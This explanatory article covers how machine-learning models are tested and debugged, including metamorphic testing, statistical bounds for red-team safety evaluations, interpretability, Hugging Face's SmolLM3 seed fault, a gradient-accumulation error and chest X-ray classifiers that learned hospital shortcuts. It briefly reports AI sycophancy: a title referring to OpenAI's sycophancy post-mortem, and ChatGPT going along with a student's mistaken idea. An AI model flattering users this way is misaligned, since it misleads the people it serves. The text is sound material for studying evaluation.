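# Testing machine-learning systems against their intended behaviour: debugging, heuristics and mathematical analysis

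## What it means to test a learned model against its intended behaviour

A machine-learning model, such as one that grades medical scans or holds a conversation, is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Programmers choose its general form and collect examples, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, from a handful to many billions, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rule the model ends up following, so nobody can tell by reading the program whether it does what its designers wanted. Its intended behaviour is what they wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Testing is the search for places where the model's actual behaviour departs from its intended behaviour. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) call any imperfection that causes such a departure a bug. Debugging is finding and removing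 the cause of an unwanted behaviour.

Some people test a learned model with heuristics, rules of thumb that often find a fault but guarantee nothing. Others run large sets of behavioural tests, rely on the impressions of experienced users, prove theorems about the model, or analyse a trained network weight by weight. How much any of these methods can establish depends on how the model was produced.

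### How a neural network is trained

Most of the models in question are neural networks. A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A very common choice of function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a unit with two inputs:

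output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1, so the unit outputs 1. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 give −0.9, so it outputs 0. The kink at zero prevents multiple layers from collapsing into a single weighted sum and makes the network a patchwork of linear functions, one for each pattern of units that are on or off.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "horse" become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

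Training uses a loss, which measures how bad an output is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is about 0.41; if it shows a horse, 2.41. For each weight, the training program works out whether a small increase or decrease would lower the average loss over a batch of examples. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with another batch, many thousands of times or more. Engineers choose the loss, the data and the arrangement of units, and this process sets the weights.

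Chatbots go through further stages of training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The resulting model can continue text fluently but is not yet an assistant. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a course on the later stages, sets out the usual next steps. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to follow instructions, and then a reward model learns from human preferences to score the quality of replies. Reinforcement learning comes after that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training program rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover things like whether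 answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI says that choosing the signals is difficult and that their relative weighting shapes the model's final behaviour.

The intended behaviour enters training only through a stand-in, such as labels or reward signals. Training adjusts the model to fit the stand-in, and nothing in the process favours the intended behaviour where the two differ.

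### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Programmers who write a function to compute income tax know what it should return for a given income. A test compares that figure with the function's actual output, and a mismatch leads them to a particular part of the code. This kind of testing depends on a specification, a written statement of intended behaviour precise enough to check the program against. It also depends on a test oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, which may be a label, a rule, a person or another model.

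Learned models seldom have a full specification. People often use machine learning because they cannot write the rule themselves; no one has defined a tumour in terms of pixels, for example. Social requirements are even harder to specify. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) gives the example of a hiring algorithm that should serve productivity, ethics and legality at once, and asks how anyone would write a function that measures ethics or legality. If someone could, engineers would add it to the loss. Companies do write down parts of what they want. OpenAI, for example, describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec, but concedes that stating goals is not enough without strong evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

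Providing an oracle is also hard, because someone has to decide which outputs are right. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a language model's answers can change with small changes in wording and that its failures may be sparse, so real confidence can require tests on millions of inputs. Few organisations can pay people to label that many, and the labellers would not always agree, since many questions have several acceptable answers. Agents are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), the same test of an agent may pass in one run and fail in the next even though the system has not changed, and developers then cannot tell a real defect from random variation in sampling.

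Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, works without labels. The tester specifies how the answers to related inputs should compare, without needing the right answer to any of them. For example, a model should classify the tone of a film review the same way after someone paraphrases it. Terragni and his group implemented 36 such relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. The group checked 937 violations by hand and found that only around 62% were true faults, because a paraphrase can change the meaning and two different outputs can both be acceptable. The method makes tests easy to produce, but it can still be unclear whether the relation should hold for a given input and whether the program has compared the two outputs correctly.

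Another way is to use a language model as the judge. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed studies that do this for software and found that in just over half of them, the verdict isn't based on any specification. This is convenient when no written specification exists, but a developer who disputes the verdict has little to appeal to beyond whatever the judging model learned in training.

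Even when everyone agrees that a neural network has failed a test, the failure does not point to a line of code. Terragni notes that the root cause may lie among billions of parameters, shaped by data that the testers never saw. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the fault: the data, the learning program that the engineers wrote, and the software framework underneath it. A mistake in any of them can show up only as low accuracy.

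Testers of ordinary software can at least measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, for instance by the share of its lines that have run. This measure means little for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all of the code. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of testing in 2019, they listed the criterion for sufficient machine-learning testing as "unknown". Seven years later, Huo and colleagues still find no widely accepted standard for agents, and report that practitioners rely on judgements that differ from project to project.

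### What a passed test supports

The standard check on a learned model is the held-out test. Engineers set aside some of the collected examples, train the model on the rest, and measure how often it is right on the examples they set aside. This gives a good estimate of how often the model will be right on new examples from the same source.

For rare and serious faults, it is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could still be after a model has passed every test. If the model fails on a proportion p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,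 recommended this formula, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.1%, which means that a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, applies the same arithmetic to safety evaluations of chatbots. The table gives the probability that a model with a known rate of harmful replies produces none during the test. The first column is for a test set the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and the second is for one the size of the largest test set Kaur examined.

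| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against one of 0.01%. Whether a rate of 0.01% matters depends on how much the model is used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of queries. At a million queries a day, a rate of 0.01% means an expected hundred failures a day.

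The bound holds only if the tests are independent, and test writers often produce many variants of one prompt. As a first approximation, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

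A more damaging condition is that the tested inputs must come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Without some assumption linking the two, a test that finds no failures sets no limit on how often the model fails in use, because the failures may all occur on inputs that are common in use but that the test hardly covered. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the prompts may well be closer to what real attackers type.

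The same limit explains how a model can pass a held-out test for the wrong reason. Lipton imagines a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange as a basketball will do very well on held-out pictures because they come from the same collection. Orange is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the designers meant the model to use. He also describes a real model, from work by Caruana and others, that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma, probably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A held-out test would have confirmed the association because it was in the data. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they might have withdrawn the treatment that produced the association.

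A tester who recalculates the bound after every run and stops as soon as it looks good no longer has a 95% bound, because each recalculation is another chance to get a good result by luck. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) construct a bound that remains valid under this practice. They also bound a different quantity, the probability that the next session shows a kind of failure nobody has seen so far, reasoning that developers can prepare for the known kinds.

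Their method works like a bet against the claim that new kinds of failure still turn up at a rate of at least u. Each session multiplies the stake by 1 + λu if it reveals no new kind of failure, and by 1 + λ(u − 1) if it does. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, so a stake that has grown twentyfold is evidence against the claim at the 5% level, whenever the tester looks. The full procedure averages over many bet sizes and starting times. The basic form still needs independent inputs from real use, but an extension allows inputs from another source if the tester knows how that source differs from real use.

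All these figures also apply to only one fixed set of weights. If engineers retrain the model to fix a fault, the tests that the old model passed do not, strictly speaking, count towards the new one.

### Looking inside the model

A model can score well on a test for the wrong reasons, so many researchers want to know how it arrives at its outputs. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand this. Lipton found that authors used the word for different things, often without defining it, and he distinguished three senses of what he calls transparency.

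Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the model's weights and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node of a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure, for example by proving that it will always settle on a unique solution. Such proofs exist for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but were lacking for the methods that train deep networks. Lipton distinguishes all three from post hoc explanations, such as a generated sentence or a highlighted patch of an image, which may tell a user something useful without showing how the model works.

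Whether a model is interpretable in the sense of simulatability depends on its size. Nobody can hold in mind a linear model with a hundred thousand inputs or a decision tree with a million nodes, although each step in them is trivial. Lipton concludes that a large enough linear model or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This casts doubt on the common belief that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Simple models can also be hard to interpret in the sense of decomposability. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity, so a reader who takes the weight at face value may conclude the opposite of what is true.

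Using meaningful parts can also make a model less accurate. A 2020 overview of the field compares two small decision trees, each three levels deep, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The first used features that a person can name, such as the digit's width and number of corners, and got 33% of its training examples right. The second used raw pixel values and got 50% right, but its split points made no visual sense.

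Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make an accurate network understandable without changing it. They reverse-engineer its weights and internal activity into an algorithm that people can follow. The work requires a good deal of mathematics, and only specialists do it. It is not obvious what a specialist achieves by succeeding, or for whom.

### A guarantee, a prediction, or an understanding

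Analysing a network may give an expert a guarantee, a prediction or an understanding that other people can use. A guarantee is a statement that holds for every input in some stated set. Formal verification aims to provide one by proving mathematically that a model meets a specification. It needs access to the weights and, as Zhang and colleagues note, scales poorly to large models, whereas testing scales well but is never complete. A prediction is a correct forecast of what the network will do on new inputs or after someone edits it. An understanding that others can use lets a colleague who reads the analysis find or repair a fault.

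We can prove or predict a model's behaviour without understanding it. A computer can prove a property by working through thousands of cases, yet a reader of the proof may learn nothing about why the property holds. Similarly, a held-out test predicts accuracy on similar inputs but doesn't show how the model produces its outputs.

A persuasive account of how a model works may also predict its behaviour badly. The blog post *EIS II*, from a series on interpretability for engineers, illustrates this with a parable based on a real incident in 2015, when a Google vision system labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a skilled researcher, Alice, traces the neurons responsible and supports her account with five kinds of evidence. But when someone edits the network as her account suggests, it begins to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks,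 sees that the training data contains hardly any Black people and has the model retrained on better data, which mostly fixes the fault. *EIS II* concludes that interpretability is a means to an end and should be judged as strictly as any other way of finding and fixing faults.

Alice and Bob are invented, so their story can show that a detailed account may fail, but not how often. One reader commented under the post that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything as a gorilla, which required neither Alice's skill nor Bob's. Another compared mechanistic work to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in nearly every respect but still worth developing. That is a fair argument for funding the research, but it gives no reason to rely on a particular analysis today.

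In the discussion that followed the 2020 overview, its author suggested that, for the purposes of AI safety, interpretability researchers could worry less about laypeople and concentrate on being useful to those who do the technical work. Good statisticians avoid misusing significance tests even though many practitioners get them wrong, and specialists might handle interpretability results with similar care. The suggestion had some appeal because experiments had found that explanations often did little for the people who received them. Another participant objected that the users of a deployed model may sometimes need to check whether it has reached a decision for a bad reason, and the author agreed. He also admitted that it was still an open question what an analysis useful only to people who know what they are doing would look like.

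The comparison with statistics is imperfect because statisticians agree on what a significance test means and can check each other's work, whereas interpretability had no such agreed standard. As Alice's case illustrates, an expert's sense of having understood a network is weak evidence by itself. A better check is to give the written analysis to someone else, ask them to predict what the network will do on a new input or after a particular change to its weights, and then run the network to test the prediction.

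## A language-model training run with a silent fault

In July 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open AI models, released a language model called SmolLM3. It has 3 billion weights, and training it on 11 trillion tokens of text took nearly a month on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). About a trillion tokens into an earlier attempt at the same run, the model was doing worse on benchmarks than its predecessor, SmolLM2, which has only 1.7 billion weights. Yet the loss was falling smoothly and no program had reported an error. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the engineers noticed the fault, found its cause and repaired it.

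The intended behaviour was that a larger model with better data would learn more from the same amount of text than a smaller one. But there was no specification of the scores such a model should reach after a trillion tokens, so the engineers needed something to compare it with.

### The search for the cause

Over the whole project, the team ran more than a hundred ablations, which are short training runs that each change one part of the recipe. It tested most design questions by training a 1-billion-weight model on 45 billion tokens, and some ablations trained the full 3-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens. By the start of the main run, the team had used ablations to test every change to the network's design and data since SmolLM2.

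The first problem in the main run was easy to notice. Within hours, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. The engineers listed three differences from the ablations: a larger dataset, a larger planned number of training steps, and possibly failing hardware. They moved the data to disks inside each machine, which dealt with an overloaded storage system, but sudden drops in speed continued. The same drops appeared on every machine they tested individually, which ruled out faulty hardware. When they cut the planned number of steps to about a hundredth, the drops shrank. The program that feeds data to the model was causing the drops by building an index that grew with the length of the run.

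After that repair and a fix to the order of the data, training ran smoothly for two days. The engineers routinely tested checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's weights, and compared the results with SmolLM2's at the same stage of training. At around a trillion tokens, they saw that the larger model was behind. Its scores were still improving, but more slowly than they should have been.

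The loss could not easily have revealed this, because SmolLM3 had a new tokenizer and a new mixture of data. As the playbook explains, the losses of two models are not directly comparable if the models split text into tokens differently, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. The benchmark results could be compared because both models faced the same questions.

The ablations had ruled out the design and the data as causes, so the engineers turned to the training software. Few untested differences remained there, and the most obvious was tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's weights among several GPUs. Each GPU computes its share of the layer, and the results are then combined. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, but SmolLM3 needed two.

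Nobody had tested this difference earlier because the 3-billion-weight ablations had also used tensor parallelism and their results had made sense. But those ablations only compared recipes with each other, and a fault that slows every run by a similar amount still leaves the better recipe ahead. The standard setup for the 1-billion-weight ablations did not use tensor parallelism, so the team had many runs with it and many without it, but no two runs that differed only in whether they used it.

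To get such a pair, the engineers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights, small enough for one GPU, twice on SmolLM3's recipe, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The run with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores. The loss was informative here because both runs used the same tokenizer and data.

The engineers then compared the weights of the two versions and read the code. A network's weights start as random numbers, which a computer generates from a value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. The training program had set the same seed on both GPUs, so the two halves of a divided layer began with matching weights.

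The harm is clearest when two units start with identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. They produce the same output for every input, and training adjusts them in the same way, so they stay identical. One unit with larger outgoing weights could compute everything they compute together. Random starting values normally prevent this duplication. Hugging Face describes the effect in SmolLM3 as correlated starting weights, which made training less efficient but did not stop it.

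The engineers fixed the fault by adding each GPU's number within its group to the seed, so that every GPU drew different random numbers. When they repeated the paired runs, the versions with and without tensor parallelism matched in loss and benchmark scores. As a further check, they trained two models with 3 billion weights, one on SmolLM2's recipe and one on SmolLM3's. Both beat the old 1.7-billion-weight model, and the new recipe beat the old one. The evidence for the diagnosis is strong because the engineers had predicted the effect of removing tensor parallelism before they knew how it did harm, and the repair removed the difference.

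They found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted training from the beginning. The faulty model was levelling off at about the same points as SmolLM2, so continuing would have produced a model of similar quality with almost twice the training compute. The restart and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the project's total. All the ablations together used two and a half times as many. Hugging Face says that because of the ablations done before the main run, tensor parallelism was the only plausible cause left.

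Hugging Face's release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), reports that the finished model outperforms Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, which are about the same size. Another fault as damaging as this one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

The hard part was suspecting the seeds. Anyone who did could have confirmed the fault without training a model, by printing the starting weights on the two GPUs and seeing that they matched.

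### Rules of thumb and what they would have caught

Practitioners have long known that training can go wrong without any error message. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set out a widely read procedure for such cases in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). He gives the example of a program that mirrors some training images to add variety but forgets to swap the labels "left" and "right" to match. The network may still work quite well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answer for them. According to Karpathy, a badly configured network will usually train and just "silently work a bit worse". (The software that serves a finished model to its users can fail quietly too, as Anthropic found with Claude.)

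His remedy is to begin with something very simple, predict what each step should do, and investigate whenever the prediction fails. A few of the predictions are exact. Before training, a classifier has no reason to prefer any answer, so it should give each of n classes a probability of about 1/n. Its loss should therefore start near

−ln(1/n) = ln(n)

Before training, the expected loss is the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.30 for 10 classes and 11.76 for a language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A much higher value means the untrained network already strongly favours some wrong answers, often because the weights in its last layer are too large. A value half as large as expected could mean the program is averaging over padding, the blank positions that fill out short texts, as well as real tokens.

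This check would have missed the SmolLM3 fault. The matching weights on two GPUs were still random, so the untrained network would have predicted the next token no better than chance, and its loss would still have started close to ln(n).

Karpathy also advises training on a single batch of a few examples, perhaps as few as two, until the network has memorised them and the loss is close to zero. A network with enough weights can do this even if it can't learn a general rule from the examples, so if the loss gets stuck, something in the path from the data to the weight updates is probably broken. For example, the program may be computing the updates without applying them. The test is little help in finding wrong labels, because a network can memorise those too. It would also have missed the SmolLM3 fault, since a model with 3 billion weights can memorise two examples even if many of its units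 start as copies of one another.

Another of his checks tests which inputs can affect which outputs. The procedure that works out the weight updates can also calculate how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. In a language model, the prediction at each position should depend only on earlier tokens. If it also depends on the token to be predicted, the model can copy the answer, and its loss will be misleadingly low. In SmolLM3, the outputs depended on the right inputs, so this check would have found nothing wrong.

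One of Karpathy's rules resembles the line of code that caused the fault. He recommends fixing the random seed so that two runs of the same program give the same result. This helps a programmer find the effect of a change, because it removes one source of variation. SmolLM3's training program fixed its seed, but it used the same one on every GPU in the group, so repeating the run would have reproduced the fault.

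Karpathy and Hugging Face both recommend changing one thing at a time, so that an engineer knows where to look if the scores fall. After two changes, either one or their interaction could be responsible. Following this rule did not reveal that SmolLM3 had a fault, because all the large ablations used the faulty software, but it led the engineers to the cause once they knew that something was wrong.

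A comparison with a known good run exposed the fault. SmolLM2's checkpoints served as a test oracle, since they gave a minimum for what a larger model should achieve at each stage. Hugging Face advises teams without such a record to ask the developers of an open model for their intermediate checkpoints. Karpathy advises starting with a copy of the simplest design that works well in the most closely related paper, which at least gives a beginner a published result to aim for. Comparison with a reference run fails if that run has the same fault, and it needs benchmarks that cover the affected behaviour. At a later stage of SmolLM3's training, benchmark scores did not reveal that a data-processing bug had deleted every system message (the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave in a conversation) from the training data. Staff discovered the bug when they chatted with the model.

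Karpathy bases his rules on his own experience and gives no figures for how often each one reveals a fault. They take little effort and the reasoning behind them is sound, so they are worth using. But a run that passes them all may still have a fault like SmolLM3's.

### A fault that algebra can settle

In October 2024 developers publicised an error in many popular training programs that can be proved with a few lines of algebra. The error was in gradient accumulation, a way of saving memory. Large batches make training steadier but may not fit on a GPU, so the program processes several small batches, adds up the weight changes computed from each, and only then updates the weights. In the example in Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a page of software documentation, four batches of 8 replace one batch of 32, and the result should be the same.

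For language models it often was not. Suppose that one small batch contains 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0 and another contains 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4.0. The total loss is 200 + 40 = 240, and dividing it by 110 tokens gives a true mean of 2.18. The faulty programs averaged the two means instead and got 3.0. In general, if small batch g has m_g tokens with a total loss of L_g, and there are G small batches, the two calculations are:

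correct loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

faulty loss = (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂ + … + L_G/m_G) / G

The faulty formula gives every small batch the same influence, however few tokens it contains. In the example, each token in the short batch has ten times as much influence on the weights as a token in the long one. The two formulas always give the same result if all the small batches have the same number of tokens, so the shortcut is harmless for many other kinds of model.

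In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael Han traced the error by both experiment and algebra. The Hans develop Unsloth, a program for adapting language models to new tasks. They kept the total batch at 16 texts and divided it into small batches of different sizes. The more small batches they used, the higher the loss. More precise arithmetic did not remove the gap, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding errors in the additions caused it. When the Hans left out the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, which showed that the division was at fault.

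They also offered a proof that the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but it assumes that every text has the same total loss. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be lower. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 1.0, the correct loss would be 1.91 and the faulty one 1.5. The Hans measured how much the error changed the trained weights and found a difference several times larger than rounding alone produced. They did not measure whether the resulting models gave worse answers.

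Two of Karpathy's checks would also have missed this error. Before training, every token has a loss of about ln(n), so all the small batches have nearly the same mean and both formulas give the expected starting value. Once a network has memorised its examples, every token has a loss near zero, and the formulas agree again. They differ between these two points, where nobody knows in advance what the loss should be.

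The error does show up when someone runs the same data through both procedures and compares the losses. This is a metamorphic test, but it avoids the false alarms that paraphrases cause because the relation between the losses follows from arithmetic. A gap larger than rounding can explain must be a fault. The engineers working on SmolLM3, by contrast, had no equation for how well a model of its size should perform after a trillion tokens.

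Although the algebra was easy, the error survived for years because someone first had to doubt that the two procedures were equivalent. According to the Hans, one researcher noticed it in 2021, and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024), published the day after their post, acknowledges that the problem had been in the company's widely used Transformers library "for some time". The company wrote a correction within 24 hours.

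### What studies of faults have found

These two cases come from developers who chose to publish their mistakes. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) gives a broader picture. It draws on 1,059 items from the code-hosting site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners, who described many faults that the online material had not revealed. A separate group of 21 developers then said which faults they had encountered. For 13 of the 15 categories in the survey, at least half of them had experienced such a fault. A later study, *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, reports that the full classification has 92 types of fault in five broad groups.

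A classification like this can only include faults that somebody noticed. Programmers are more likely to ask for help with a program that crashes or learns nothing than with one that trains slightly worse than it should, so public posts probably under-represent silent faults.

It is also hard to turn the reports into a reliable test for debugging tools. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), a study of language models as debuggers, began with an existing benchmark of 58 faulty models and their repaired versions. The researchers discarded a case if it did not match the original report, if they could not reproduce the fault, or if the repair brought no statistically significant improvement. Only 9 cases remained, of which 7 combined two or more types of fault and one had five. Such cases are hard to debug by changing one thing at a time, because correcting one of several faults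 may produce little visible improvement.

Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, matched published techniques to Humbatova's classification and found that researchers had explicitly addressed only 48% of the debugging challenges. The techniques left out 52.6% of the issues reported on GitHub and 70.3% of the problems that practitioners had raised in interviews. The survey included only peer-reviewed papers that tested a technique on real faults, so it may have missed useful tools that developers share informally. The most common unsolved problems included processing specialised data, working with hard-to-use software frameworks, and understanding models and their training.

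*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024), a paper about a visual debugging tool, describes building deep-learning models as still a process of trial and error, guided mainly by experience and a few known best practices. Developers often judge a model by its loss and accuracy, which reduce everything that happens inside it to a few numbers. The paper adds that finding an error may take several techniques, because the error often has no definite connection to its source.

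### Language models as debuggers

Language models can suggest causes and write repairs, but a person who cannot judge the suggestions may gain little from them. Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave eight students a faulty machine-learning program and access to ChatGPT. The participants knew how to build simple models but were not experts. The program was meant to predict which people had high incomes, using a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined. The researchers had planted three problems:

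- The trees could grow so complex that they memorised the training data.
- The program split the data into training and test sets without shuffling it first.
- One income group was much rarer than the other, and the program did nothing to compensate.

In one hour, two participants dealt with all three problems, four with two, and the other two with one. The researchers counted any sound attempt at a correctly identified problem, whether or not it improved the program. They measured improvement on held-out data with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the high earners with few false alarms. The original program scored 0.16, and the researchers' best random forest scored about 0.32. The participants' final programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one participant made the program worse.

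Participants' final scores correlated closely with their scores on a short machine-learning quiz taken beforehand (r = 0.93), but not with their self-reported experience. Four of the five best scorers had directed ChatGPT with specific questions in at least half of their exchanges. Others asked what was wrong with the code and followed the reply. ChatGPT also tended to go along with mistaken ideas. When one participant asked for code to put the inputs on a common scale, which a random forest does not need, ChatGPT supplied it.

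Eight people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the study had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much ChatGPT helped. The participants used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was not the best available at the time. A stronger model might well find all three planted problems by itself, but someone would still need to know whether 0.28 was a good score. The participants could not tell, because nobody had told them what score a correct program could achieve.

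A more recent approach gives the language model the results of standard checks. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that runs up to 80 automatic checks on the data, the split between training and test sets, and the model's performance. Three AI agents interpret the results in parallel. Another agent combines their findings, looks for possible causes, searches the web for recommended practice, and ranks the problems by severity.

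In a consulting project on measuring food waste from photographs, the tool found that 75% of the labels in the test set never appeared in the training set. It also found large differences in brightness and colour between the two sets, a sign that the people taking the photographs had not followed a standard procedure. To spot this by eye, someone would have had to look through hundreds of images. The automatic checks measured both problems, and the language models explained them and recommended what to do.

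This is a single case from a company that Seydou and Sharma cannot name, and they were still planning a large-scale evaluation. None of the checks they describe examines a model's starting weights, so the tool probably would not have found SmolLM3's repeated seed. They also warn that the agents may invent a diagnosis, and say a person must still review the results.

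## Chest X-ray classifiers that learned the hospital along with the disease

The fault in SmolLM3 was found because it lowered the model's benchmark scores. A shortcut can instead raise a model's score on a held-out test, so the usual check makes the model look better than it is. This happened with networks trained to detect pneumonia, and later COVID-19, in chest X-rays.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

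Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. The labelled rate of pneumonia was 34.2% for Mount Sinai, 1.2% for NIH and 1.0% for Indiana. Mount Sinai's rate was probably high because most of its images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to be moved to the radiology department. Its labels also counted pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

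The team used a convolutional network with about 7 million weights, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each version's AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. None of the test images had been used in training.

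| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 when the test mixed their images. It scored 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, about the same as the single-source networks scored on images from their own hospitals. So it was hardly better than they were at telling sick patients from healthy ones within the same hospital.

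An invented example shows how mixing hospitals can raise a score. Two hospitals contribute 1,000 X-rays each:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 980 |

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and rates every image from hospital A as more suspicious than every image from hospital B. Pairing each image that shows pneumonia with each one that doesn't gives 420 × 1,580 = 663,600 pairs. In 400 × 980 = 392,000 of these, the image with pneumonia is from A and the one without is from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 20 × 600 = 12,000 pairs, the hospitals are reversed and the model ranks them wrongly. In the other 259,600, both images are from the same hospital and the model scores them equally, which counts as half a correct ranking.

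AUC = (392,000 + 0.5 × 259,600) / 663,600 = 0.79

This model would have an AUC of 0.5 on images from either hospital alone. If it could also detect disease in the lungs well enough to reach 0.70 within each hospital, its AUC on the mixed test would be 0.86.

Zech and colleagues applied the same rule to their real test images, and ranking by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's own AUC also fits the pattern. If it had ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, while keeping its AUCs of 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital, its AUC on the mixed test would have been about 0.93.

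On the Indiana images, where the network could not use the hospital to help predict pneumonia, it scored 0.815. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885 because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. Training on both sources may have helped somewhat, since the other two networks scored lower on these images. But anyone relying on the mixed test would have expected a much better score. With the threshold set to catch 95% of cases, the network raised a false alarm on 29% of the images without pneumonia in the mixed test and on 77% of those from Indiana.

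### Evidence that the networks used the hospital

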